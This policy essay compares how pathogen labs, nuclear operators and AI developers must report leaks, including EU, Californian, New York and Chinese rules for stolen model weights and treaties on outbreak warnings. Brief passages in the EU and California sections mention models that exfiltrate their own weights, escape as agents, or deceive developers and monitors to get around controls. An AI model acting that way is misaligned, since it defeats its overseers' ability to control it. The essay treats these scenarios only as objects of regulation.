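No laboratory raised the alarm about the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 or the foot-and-mouth leak at Pirbright in 2007. The leaks became known because people fell ill at Sverdlovsk and cattle fell ill at Pirbright. Copying a model's weights file makes nobody ill, so the first outward sign of a secret theft might be an attack.

This matters less for incidents that somebody witnesses. The American government learned of 273 releases in 2024 without anyone falling ill, because people noticed an accident or identified a dangerous culture. An engineer who mistakenly uploads weights to a public page, or loses a laptop with a copy on it, can also report what happened. The rules for such reports would need little change. A facility could send a short notice at once and a full account within a week, and would have to report even if it believed it had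 deleted the stray copy.

Secret copying is a harder problem, and the pathogen rules do not handle it well either. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the spores descended from a flask at an Army laboratory, although a National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove this. If the FBI was right, the culprit needed only a small sample to grow more, and the flask stayed where it was, so an inventory check would have found nothing missing. The same would be true after someone copied a weights file.

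The American definitions of theft and loss rest on the assumption that something is gone. On Form 3, a facility reports whether it has found the material and how long it was missing. These details mean little when a file is copied and the original stays on its server. A form for model weights would need to cover which version leaked, who could read it and how much data left the network.

The duty to report "upon discovery" also has a weakness, because a laboratory that never looks for losses has nothing to report. A worker's illness may still reveal that a pathogen has escaped, but a model facility that kept no record of outgoing data could remain unaware of a leak indefinitely without breaking such a rule. The rule would also have to require facilities to check for leaks.

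The list of warning signs may be the most useful part of the American rules. Lost passwords, altered records and missing drives matter at least as much for a weights file as for a freezer of samples. Under the pathogen rules, these warnings go first to the Responsible Official, though some go further. In 2024 the programme passed on to the FBI reports of a trespasser and a suspected phishing email. The case for routinely telling the government is stronger for weights, because a warning sign may be the only evidence of a leak that anyone sees. The drawback is many false alarms, since every large organisation receives phishing emails.

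Record-keeping requirements would also apply to AI models, but with a longer retention period. American laboratories must record who enters the areas where they keep select agents and retain those records for three years. Old samples can also lie forgotten in freezers. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a training company's summary of a proposed rule change, cites at least 100 discoveries of select agents at unregistered facilities since 2003, including some agents left behind by departed staff. The proposal would create a separate form for such discoveries. Copies of a model could similarly sit on a former researcher's drive for years, so investigators would need access logs from when that person worked there.

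Finally, outsiders would need somewhere to report leaks. Unregistered laboratories filed most of the American release reports in 2024, and in the LLaMA case anyone who visited 4chan could see the torrent. A company that hosts models, or a security researcher who recognises a leaked file, could easily learn of a leak before the facility does. Either could tell the host state directly if the law named a contact and protected them from punishment for having opened the file.

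## What AI developers must already report to governments

Some AI developers already have to report incidents to a regulator, under laws written mainly for commercial products. The European Union and California have the most detailed rules. They differ on whether a developer must report that someone has copied a model's weights, or only that someone has been hurt as a result.

### The European Union

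The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission can add others. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act covers companies that place models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based. Those whose models pose systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. They must also ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*.

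A voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. The chairs of that part assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. A company that signs the Code agrees to send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Such breaches expressly include "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", which the Code defines as access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. The five days begin once the company reasonably suspects that its model was involved, even if nobody was harmed. The company has ten days to report a death.

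The same deadline applies to cyberattacks, so the Code also covers some agent escapes. The first report gives the dates, the chain of events, any known harm and the company's response, and the analysis of causes can follow later. In November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). After the first report, the company sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Resolving it means taking corrective measures and repairing the harm "if possible", so a company could send its final report on a leak while copies were still circulating.

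The Code also requires signatories to look for incidents. They agree to check police reports, news and social media, and to tell users and other outsiders how to report an incident. They must keep the records for at least five years.

The five-day rule has some weak points. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and the theft of a file is not among them. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own, so a signatory could argue that it didn't have to report a theft, though the Code's explicit mention of stolen weights would weaken that argument. A company that hasn't signed the Code has a stronger argument, since only the Act binds it. Meta, whose LLaMA leaked in 2023, declined to sign in 2025. *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, an analysis by the law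 firm Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves open.

A leak by an approved researcher is another doubtful case, because nobody has broken into the company's storage and the researcher was allowed to have the file. The AI Office could reasonably answer that the researcher had no authority to share it, and that the Code's list of breaches is not exhaustive. But the text would be clearer if it covered any unauthorised copy.

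### How well EU companies must guard the weights

Signatories must protect a model from theft until they publish its weights or securely delete them. At a minimum, they must plan for outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They must also plan for insider threats, which under the Code include accidental leaks and a model that copies itself out. They must plan for a foreign intelligence service only if it is among the other attackers they expect. A host state that adopted this minimum for its permitted facilities would leave them exposed to such a service.

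The Code drops these security measures for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This makes sense for ordinary models, because a thief would gain little, but it fits hazardous research models less well. Because the exemption depends on capability, it could cover an otherwise mediocre model that researchers have trained to deceive, even though its disposition to deceive is what makes it dangerous.

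### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in the AGORA library of AI laws, the theft of model weights is such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that discovers a theft before anyone is hurt therefore has no duty to report it.

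Two other parts of the definition can cover incidents in which nobody is injured. A developer must report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, causing more than $1 billion in damage. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that tricked its monitors and copied itself out might qualify before doing any harm. But this part excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, which is how researchers would normally study a deceptive model.

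SB 53 uses a wider definition for whistleblower protection than for reporting. In the whistleblower provisions, the clause on stolen weights also covers damage to property and applies to smaller models. This wider definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it doesn't extend the developer's duty to report.

| | EU, for companies that signed the Code | California |
|---|---|---|
| Is copying the weights enough? | Yes | No, unless death, injury or another listed event follows |
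| Deadline | Five days after the company becomes aware | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives the report? | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services, or in urgent cases a suitable authority such as the police |
| May it go to another state? | Yes, to foreign regulators that have agreed to keep it confidential | The law lists the federal government and state bodies but no foreign government |
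| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violating the Act | $1 million per violation |

The fine in California's SB 53 applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so. Members of the public may report incidents too. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized yearly summary. If developers follow the law's definition of an incident closely, most thefts of model weights will not appear in the summary.

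New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Developers report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered the theft or accidental release of weights if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, so the state could have learned of a dangerous leak before an attack. Later amendments matched the act's definitions to California's, apparently including the requirement that someone be hurt.

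### Federal law and China

As of autumn 2026, no US federal statute specifically requires AI developers to report stolen weights, though some general rules might apply. Companies listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but a stolen research model might not matter to a large company's share price. A 2022 law provides for companies in critical industries to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but this duty depends on a detailed rule that the responsible agency postponed into 2026. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, if one is adopted, in place of its own.

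China has the shortest deadlines. Since November 2025 its Cyberspace Administration has required companies that run networks to report serious cybersecurity incidents, generally within four hours, and within one hour for critical infrastructure. An ordinary company reports to the cyberspace authority of its province. The rules, which are not specific to AI, grade incidents by measures such as financial loss, the amount of personal data exposed and the threat to national security. A developer could therefore have to report the theft of a valuable model before anyone was hurt, but the theft of a cheap research model might not reach the lowest grade unless officials considered it a threat to national security.

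### Models built only for research

The AI Act mostly covers models that reach the market, which hazardous research models rarely do. Article 2(6), as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, exempts models "specifically developed" and put to use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is put on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research and prototyping before that point. According to the preamble, the reason is that the law "should respect freedom of science".

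The scope of these exemptions is disputed. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. He calls this an open question but argues that much internal use is covered. He reads the words "specifically" and "sole" in the scientific exemption strictly, so a model with any second purpose does not qualify. He also distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product, which is exempt only until the company puts the model to use.

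The most important step in his argument concerns models that a company builds into a larger system for its own staff. Under the Act, supplying a system "for own use" can count as putting it into service. Under the preamble, a company's own model counts as placed on the market when the company builds it into such a system and puts the system into service. On this reading, a company could owe the full set of duties for a model that no customer has ever used. The main difficulty is that the same part of the preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

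Pistillo is mainly concerned with powerful models that help companies develop better ones. Even his strict reading of Article 2(6) would exempt a model that an institute trained to deceive, studied and never used for anything else, because such a model has the sole purpose the article describes. A leak would probably not change this, because placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of business, and the developer does not supply the model when a thief uploads it.

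Dangerous versions of commercial models are treated differently, because "model" in the Code covers the various versions of a model with systemic risk, including the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards. Suppose a signatory removed the safeguards from a model it sells in Europe, to test the worst it could do, and someone stole that version. There would be a strong case for reporting the theft within five days.

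California's SB 53 has no research exemption. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it, and the reporting form must include a question on whether an incident involved internal use. But the law's computing threshold excludes most research models. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which by the usual estimate took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, roughly an eighteenth of the EU threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. If a model of that size leaked today as LLaMA did, neither law would normally require a report.

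An institute that fine-tunes someone else's large model mostly falls outside these rules too. SB 53 counts the original training towards a model's total, but its duties apply only to a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power. In Europe, Commission guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original computing power. The fine-tuning described earlier used about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, far less than that.

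### Who would have heard of the hypothetical leak

To apply these laws to the invented case of States A, B and C, suppose that A's institute learns on 1 March that its hacking model is on a file-sharing network. The attack on C's hospitals injures patients on 1 July, and the institute learns on 10 July that the attackers used its model.

If the institute made the model by tuning a small open-weight one, the EU and American AI laws would not require a report on either date, wherever A was. The model would be too small for any of them, and in the EU the research exemption would probably also apply. If A were China, the institute might have to inform its provincial cyberspace authority on 1 March, within four hours, but only if the incident was serious enough to be graded.

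Suppose instead that the facility belongs to a large AI company and the leaked file is a version of its leading commercial model with the safeguards removed. The company sells the model in Europe and has signed the Code. It should report the leak to the AI Office by 6 March, nearly four months before the attack. If the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the company, once it knew about the hospitals, would have until 12 July to report again.

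Under California's law, the same company would have nothing to report in March. It would have to tell the Office of Emergency Services by 25 July, or a suitable authority by 11 July if more people were in imminent danger. Under New York's act, the deadline would be 13 July, assuming the act was in force and its definition matches California's.

If this company were American, the AI Office in Brussels would be the first regulator to learn of the leak, and the host state's government might not hear of it until patients had been hurt. The university in B would have no duty under EU or American AI laws, because it did not develop the model, even if the copy had come from one of its computers. The AI Office could pass the March report to C's regulator if the two had a confidentiality arrangement, but the Act would not require it to.

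## How states warn each other of outbreaks and nuclear accidents

In the invented case of the leaked hacking model, no existing AI law would have required State A to warn State C. Governments do have to warn each other of dangerous outbreaks under the International Health Regulations, which WHO administers. They must also warn each other of nuclear accidents under the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a similar role. Both treaties require notification, a formal message by which a state tells other states or an international body of an event. Each notification concerns a single event, unlike the yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention.

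The Regulations originally required states to report only listed diseases. The 1969 version listed six, and by 1981 governments had cut these to cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). SARS was a new disease when it began spreading in southern China in late 2002, so it was not on the list and the Regulations did not require China to report it. The 2005 revision extended the duty to any event that might become a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response.

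Governments amended the Regulations again in 2022 and 2024. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the full text with the 2024 changes marked. Those changes took effect for most states on 19 September 2025. A count made after December 2025 in *Update from the World Health Organization* (Shideed and Barragán Montes) put 184 of the 197 parties under the new text. It did not bind Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, the Philippines or the United States. Kennedy and Rubio announced the US rejection in July 2025 in *Joint Statement by Secretary of Health and Human Services Robert F. Kennedy* (2025). Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected the 2022 amendments and so had until March 2026 to decide on the later ones. A state can withdraw a rejection at any time, so the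 list may change. The main duties to notify and to answer questions are older than these amendments and bind all 197 parties.

### How an outbreak becomes a notice

Each state must have an office, the National IHR Focal Point, that WHO can reach at any hour. Clinics and local health services report unusual illness upwards, and national officials assess it with a flowchart in Annex 2 of the Regulations. For four diseases, the officials have nothing to weigh. A single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or a new subtype of human influenza requires a notice, so one infected laboratory worker would be enough. For other events of possible international concern, including outbreaks of cholera, Ebola or an unknown disease, they ask four questions:

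1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two of the four questions is yes, the state must notify WHO. Otherwise it reassesses when it learns more. The fourth question is whether other governments are likely to respond with restrictions such as travel bans. A state that expects a travel ban may want to keep quiet for that reason, but that expectation already gives it one of the two yes answers that oblige it to report.

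The state must send the notice within 24 hours of its assessment, not of the first case. A government that is slow to assess an outbreak can give notice weeks after the first case and still meet the deadline. Annex 1 partly closes this gap by requiring states to develop the capacity to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, though this is worded as a capacity to build rather than a time limit for each event. After the first notice, the state must keep sending the information it has, such as laboratory results, numbers of cases and deaths, the source of the risk and the measures it has taken.

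An "event" under the International Health Regulations can be an occurrence that merely "creates a potential for disease", so on a natural reading, a serious containment failure at a laboratory could qualify before anyone fell ill. A separate article requires a state with evidence of an unexpected or unusual event that may become an international emergency to give WHO all relevant public health information, "irrespective of origin or source". WHO's overview, *International Health Regulations*, describes the duty to notify in similar terms. A government therefore cannot withhold a notice because the outbreak began with an accident or a crime, or because it doesn't yet know the origin. For events below the threshold for notification, the 2024 amendments changed "may" to "should", so states should now keep WHO informed and consult it.

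WHO can also act on reports from other sources, such as journalists and doctors. It must first ask the state concerned to verify the report, and the state must reply within 24 hours with at least an acknowledgement and whatever public health information it has. WHO then offers to help assess the risk. If the state declines, WHO should share what it knows with other governments when the danger is great enough. Before 2024 the wording was "may" rather than "should". A state that discovers an imported case must also, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours, even though the outbreak is in another state.

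WHO may use a state's notice to verify and assess the event and to help the state, but it must generally withhold the information from other states until one of several conditions is met. These include a formal declaration of an emergency, confirmed international spread, and evidence that the state can't contain the outbreak. This protects a government that reports early from an immediate reaction abroad, but it also leaves neighbouring states uninformed for a while.

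### The Wuhan cluster and the four questions

On 31 December 2019 the health commission in Wuhan, China, announced 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause, seven of them severe. Many patients had links to a seafood market. The commission reported no clear evidence that the disease passed between people. An official applying Annex 2 that day, with only these facts, would have had to answer its questions as follows.

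The impact was probably serious. Nobody was known to have died, but a quarter of the patients were severely ill, and under the guidance in Annex 2 even very few cases can pose a significant risk. The event was clearly unusual, because doctors could not identify the cause. Those two answers were enough to require a notice. International spread was harder to judge, because the commission had found no clear sign of transmission but Wuhan had a busy international airport. Travel or trade restrictions were a real possibility for a city with an unexplained pneumonia, given how governments had reacted to SARS. An official determined to avoid a notice could have answered no on impact and, citing the lack of evidence, no on spread, which would have left the decision to a guess about whether other governments would impose restrictions.

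WHO learned of the cluster from public sources. Its office in China found the commission's statement online on 31 December, and ProMED, an email service on disease outbreaks, circulated a report the same day. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for verification on 1 January. The Regulations allow 24 hours for a reply, but the authorities replied on 3 January, by which time they had counted 44 cases. A Wuhan doctor had reported suspicious cases to the local authorities by 27 December, at least four days before WHO found the statement.

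The 2024 amendments added a phrase to Annex 2 that describes the Wuhan cluster almost exactly. Officials must now apply the four questions to events that include "clusters of cases of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause". The change makes clear that they must assess such a cluster, but they still decide the answers. In a study published in 2011, Haustein and colleagues gave ten fictitious events to the responsible officials in more than 100 countries and found that the officials often disagreed about which ones to notify. Those officials had no political reason to prefer one answer, but a government with a real outbreak may have one.

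### How quickly warnings arrive

Governments and the public now hear of outbreaks sooner than they did in the 1990s. Chan and colleagues (2010) examined 281 outbreaks that WHO had verified between 1996 and 2009. The typical time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from about 30 days to about 14, and the time to the first public report fell from about 40 days to 19. The revised Regulations can't explain all of this improvement, because they came into force only in 2007 and internet use grew throughout the period. The study also didn't measure how quickly states notified WHO.

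Most of the delay seems to come before anyone has a duty to send a notice. A 2023 study by Bochner and colleagues reviewed 41 outbreaks in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Local services detected only about half of the outbreaks within a week, but in about seven out of ten, someone told the responsible health authority within a day of detection. A stricter deadline for notices would not have helped with the outbreaks detected later.

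The first report of an outbreak often comes from someone other than the government. Heymann and Rodier, who worked on outbreaks at WHO, wrote in 2001 that more than 60 per cent of initial reports came from unofficial sources. At that time, before the 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations, states had to report only three diseases, so the figure does not measure how often governments break their obligations today. It helps explain why the drafters of the revision gave WHO the right to use unofficial reports and to require governments to respond to them.

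### What South Africa paid for reporting Omicron

South Africa reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus to WHO on 24 November 2021, and its scientists announced it publicly the next day. Britain suspended flights from six southern African countries from 26 November, the day WHO named the variant Omicron. The United States restricted travellers from eight countries in the region from 29 November. WHO counted 56 countries with travel measures against the variant by 28 November, four days after the report.

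The South African government complained that other countries were punishing it for its skill in detecting variants. The restrictions came at the start of the summer tourist season, and scientists warned that the loss of flights was also delaying supplies for their laboratories. Omicron had already reached the Netherlands, where officials later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa had reported the variant. WHO advised against blanket travel bans, partly because they could discourage countries from reporting.

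A government that imposed a ban could argue that it knew little about the variant and that even a short delay would give hospitals time to prepare. This is a reasonable argument for some restrictions, but it doesn't explain why the country that gave the warning should bear the cost. There is little direct evidence on how much the bans discouraged reporting. South African scientists were still among the first to report two further variants, BA.4 and BA.5, in April 2022. But South Africa has strong independent laboratories, and a government with more control over its scientists might be deterred from reporting.

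The Regulations allow a state to go further than WHO recommends if it bases its measures on scientific principles and the available evidence, and if they restrict traffic no more than reasonably available alternatives would. If the state turns travellers or goods away, or holds them up for more than 24 hours, it must tell WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons. WHO can ask it to reconsider, and the state must review the measure within three months. Britain lifted its Omicron travel restrictions after about three weeks and the United States after about a month, both before a review was due.

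A state subject to another state's ban can ask for consultations, and since the 2024 amendments it can do so through WHO's Director-General, who may help the two sides agree. It cannot make the other state lift the ban, and the Regulations do not provide compensation for lost trade. They do allow WHO to send experts, and the 2024 text also commits WHO to easing access to medicines and vaccines during an emergency and sets up a mechanism to find money for public health systems. A poor country with an outbreak it can't control may value this help highly, but South Africa had found Omicron with its own laboratories and needed open borders more than experts.

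A state that stays silent faces no sanction under the Regulations. Governments disagreed about compliance when they negotiated the 2024 amendments, and the committee they then created to support implementation must work in a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" way. States can take a dispute to arbitration only if both have accepted it. Because there is no penalty to reduce, a safe harbour, which lowers sanctions for a party that reports promptly and fully, would serve no purpose. A government deciding whether to report must therefore weigh a likely and immediate loss against the embarrassment of being found out later. Outbreaks are usually discovered because patients travel and doctors abroad examine them, which puts pressure on governments to report. That pressure would be much weaker for stolen model weights.

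### Chernobyl and the 1986 convention

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off radiation alarms, and the Swedes soon established that the contamination had not come from their plant. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation and at first got none. The Soviet news agency announced the accident that evening, nearly three days after the explosion. By then the fallout had crossed several borders, and governments had lost time they could have used to keep people indoors and cattle off contaminated grass.

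The Soviet Union had no general treaty obligation to warn other states earlier. The IAEA had published guidelines in 1985, but they were voluntary. After Chernobyl, governments negotiated the Early Notification Convention in a few weeks and adopted it on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion. It came into force a month later. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 133 parties, including four international organisations.

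The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to notify others when three conditions are met. The accident must involve a listed type of facility or activity, such as a reactor, a fuel plant, a waste store or a shipment of nuclear fuel, belonging to the state or to a company under its jurisdiction or control. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape. The release must also have crossed a border, or be capable of doing so, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The Convention uses "accident" in the everyday sense, which does not imply that the state was free of fault.

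The state must then notify the IAEA and the countries that are or may be physically affected "forthwith". The treaty gives no number of hours. This first message covers the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact place. The state must promptly follow it with the details that it has:

- the facility or activity involved, the assumed or established cause, and how the accident is likely to develop;
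- the quantity, composition and height of the release, and how it will probably behave over time;
- weather and water conditions, with forecasts, and the results of environmental monitoring;
- the protective measures that the state has taken or plans outside the site.

Nearly everything on this list helps a neighbour to protect its population. For example, it can use the height of the release and the wind forecast to estimate where the fallout will land. The notifying state must update the information as the emergency develops and, as far as is reasonably practicable, respond promptly when an affected country asks for more. It may give details in confidence, which restricts how others can use them. The IAEA must pass the initial notice on to all parties and member states at once, whereas WHO generally holds an early notice back.

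The list of facilities and activities whose accidents states must report does not include nuclear weapons. A state "may" report other accidents, such as damage to a warhead, but does not have to. The five states that had openly tested nuclear weapons by 1986 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) each declared that they intended to report such accidents voluntarily. Their declarations let them join without accepting a duty to disclose military secrets. However, the list does include "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which on its face would cover the reactor of a military submarine.

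The Convention has no counterpart to WHO's power to demand verification. Its duty to answer questions applies to a state "providing information", so a state that has sent nothing can argue that it owes no answers. This gap mattered in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. The IAEA asked governments in the region whether they knew of a source, and none reported an accident. In a 2019 study, Masson and colleagues traced the release to the southern Urals and judged Russia's Mayak reprocessing plant the likely origin. Russia denied any accident there. Even if the plant was the source, Russia could have argued that the release required no notice because the levels measured elsewhere in Europe were too low to threaten health, and the release therefore lacked safety significance for any other state.

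The treaty has no penalty for failing to notify either, but it gives states a stronger means of taking a dispute to court. If two parties cannot settle a dispute within a year, either can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of them opted out when it joined. No state has done this over a late or missing notice.

### Triggers, effects abroad and the first report

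A short list of notifiable events is quick to apply and hard to dispute, as long as someone keeps it up to date. SARS was a new disease and was not on the list when it emerged, so the Regulations then in force did not require states to report it. An open-ended trigger can cover new dangers, but it leaves the decision to officials whose country may lose trade if they report honestly. The current Regulations combine the two by requiring notice of four diseases in every case and using a set of questions to decide whether other events must be reported. A rule on hazardous research models could do the same by naming certain models whose leak is always notifiable. Every named model would have to be one that the host state had licensed, so the drafters would at least know what to list, whereas the drafters of a disease list cannot name diseases that are still unknown.

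Under the Early Notification Convention, the duty to warn also depends on whether the release could matter to another country. Experts can estimate this for radioactive material from its quantity and the weather, but nobody can estimate it for a leaked weights file, which may stay on one laptop or reach every continent within an hour. If a treaty on AI leaks required actual harm abroad, the warning would come only after an attack. Nearly every leak of a dangerous model would meet a test of possible harm, so the drafters could drop the test and require a warning whenever an unauthorised copy exists. The Convention also requires a warning to states that "may be physically affected", but the host state of a leaked model could not identify them in advance. It would have to warn every party, or a central body that could do so.

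Drafters must also decide who may give the first warning. Under the Convention, the formal warning comes from the state where the accident happened, but neighbours can detect an unreported accident from its fallout. Copied weights leave no such trace, so a central body for AI would have a greater need for a power like WHO's to act on reports from outside the state concerned, including from other governments. False claims would be common, because anyone can give an ordinary file the name of a dangerous model. A request for verification within 24 hours would filter these out, as the facility can compare the file with its records in minutes.

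The delay still does harm if the host state is the one that has to answer. After COVID-19, an independent panel appointed by WHO recommended letting WHO publish information on possible pandemics immediately, without the approval of the government concerned. The 2024 amendments did not go that far, and WHO must still consult that government before it acts on an unofficial report. For a model already on a public file-sharing network, a day of consultation gives more people time to download it, and secrecy during that day protects only the host state.

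## Yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

A government that receives an urgent notice of a leak may not know whether the laboratory was supposed to have what leaked. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention send each other yearly reports on their laboratories, which can help the government find out.

The Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons. States may still keep dangerous microbes for medicine, protection and other peaceful work, in types and quantities that such work justifies. The Convention has 189 members but no international organisation to implement it. Members rely on a small unit in Geneva, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, which described its work in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

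### What states report

Members agreed on the yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, in 1986. They extended the reports in 1991 and made small changes in 2011. Each state should report on the previous calendar year by 15 April.

The Convention's text does not mention the reports, so a state that sends none breaks a political commitment but not the treaty. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs nevertheless calls participation a requirement in its *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015), because the 1986 conference decided by consensus that states "are to implement" the measures. Members still disagreed at talks in August 2025. Some treated the reports as voluntary, others saw an obligation to take part, and several wanted to settle the matter by making the reports mandatory, according to CBW Events' daily account,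 *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025).

There are six forms. Two cover scientific publications and national laws, and the other four bear more directly on leaks:

| Form | What a state declares | What other states could learn from it after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories at the highest level of containment, with their location, funding, size and types of microbe | Whether the suspected laboratory was on the list |
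| A, part 2 | Biological defence programmes and their main facilities, at any level of containment | Whether a suspected defence laboratory was on the list, and what it worked on |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | Where and when people fell ill, and how many |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes, back to 1946 | Whether the state once worked on the same microbe as a weapon |
| G | Plants that make vaccines for people | Where the state has equipment that could grow microbes in bulk |

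Form B is the only form likely to reveal a leak itself, and it can do so only if the leak causes an outbreak. No form covers a stolen sample, a missing vial or a worker's needle-prick. Form B's instructions list several kinds of outbreak as especially important to report, including those with no obvious cause and those near a laboratory declared on Form A. A state should send a first report promptly, without waiting for April. Members agreed in 2011 that there is no universal standard for what counts as an unusual outbreak, so each government decides for itself.

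A civilian laboratory that worked on nothing more dangerous than anthrax would not have to appear on Form A, because scientists usually handle anthrax below the highest level of containment. A defence laboratory should appear in part 2 of the form. The UN guide includes an example adapted from a German report, which lists the army's microbiology institute in Munich. Germany reported the institute's 65 staff, its funding of about €5 million in 2011, the floor area of its laboratories and the groups of microbes it studied, including the one to which anthrax belongs.

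### Who reports, and who reads the reports

Participation has grown steadily since 2017. States sent 106 reports in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). By 12 September 2025, the support unit had received 108 for that year and expected to pass the record. Daniel Feakes, who heads the unit, said in an August 2025 briefing that 35 members had never sent a report, down from 62 in 2020 (United Nations, 2025, machine transcript). He credited much of the progress to donor-funded training and warned that it could be reversed if the funding stopped.

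Most of the reports are closed to the public. Of the 102 that Feakes's unit had received by then, 65 per cent were open only to other member states. The remaining 35 per cent, about 36 reports, were public and came from fewer than one in five of the Convention's members.

Governments rarely read each other's reports either. At a workshop in late 2024, Feakes's unit asked officials whether they looked at other countries' reports. Only 7 per cent did so regularly, while 30 per cent hardly ever did and 29 per cent never did. About 60 people answered, and Feakes cautioned that they might not be representative. But they were the officials responsible for the Convention in their own countries, who would be expected to take more interest than most.

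*BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, also raises concerns about whether the reports are complete and accurate, and about how little analysis they receive. Feakes said that in many countries the official who compiles the report has no legal authority to demand information from other agencies, which is one cause of gaps. If a laboratory is missing from a report, a foreign reader can't easily tell whether a ministry didn't answer a request or the government is hiding something.

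### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began to fall ill with anthrax. The spores had come from Compound 19, a military research site in the city with an anthrax production plant. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the release to staff removing a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, after which the machines ran for several hours. Much of what outsiders know about the filter comes from Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet weapons programme who later moved to the United States. He had not worked at the site and heard the story from others, so the details about the filter are less certain than the release.

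Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting*, which used the outbreak to test a system for detecting attacks, counts 77 confirmed cases of inhaled anthrax and 68 deaths in 43 days. According to the paper, the release may have been as small as several milligrams of spores. Some witnesses put the death toll at about 105. Nobody can settle the number, because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

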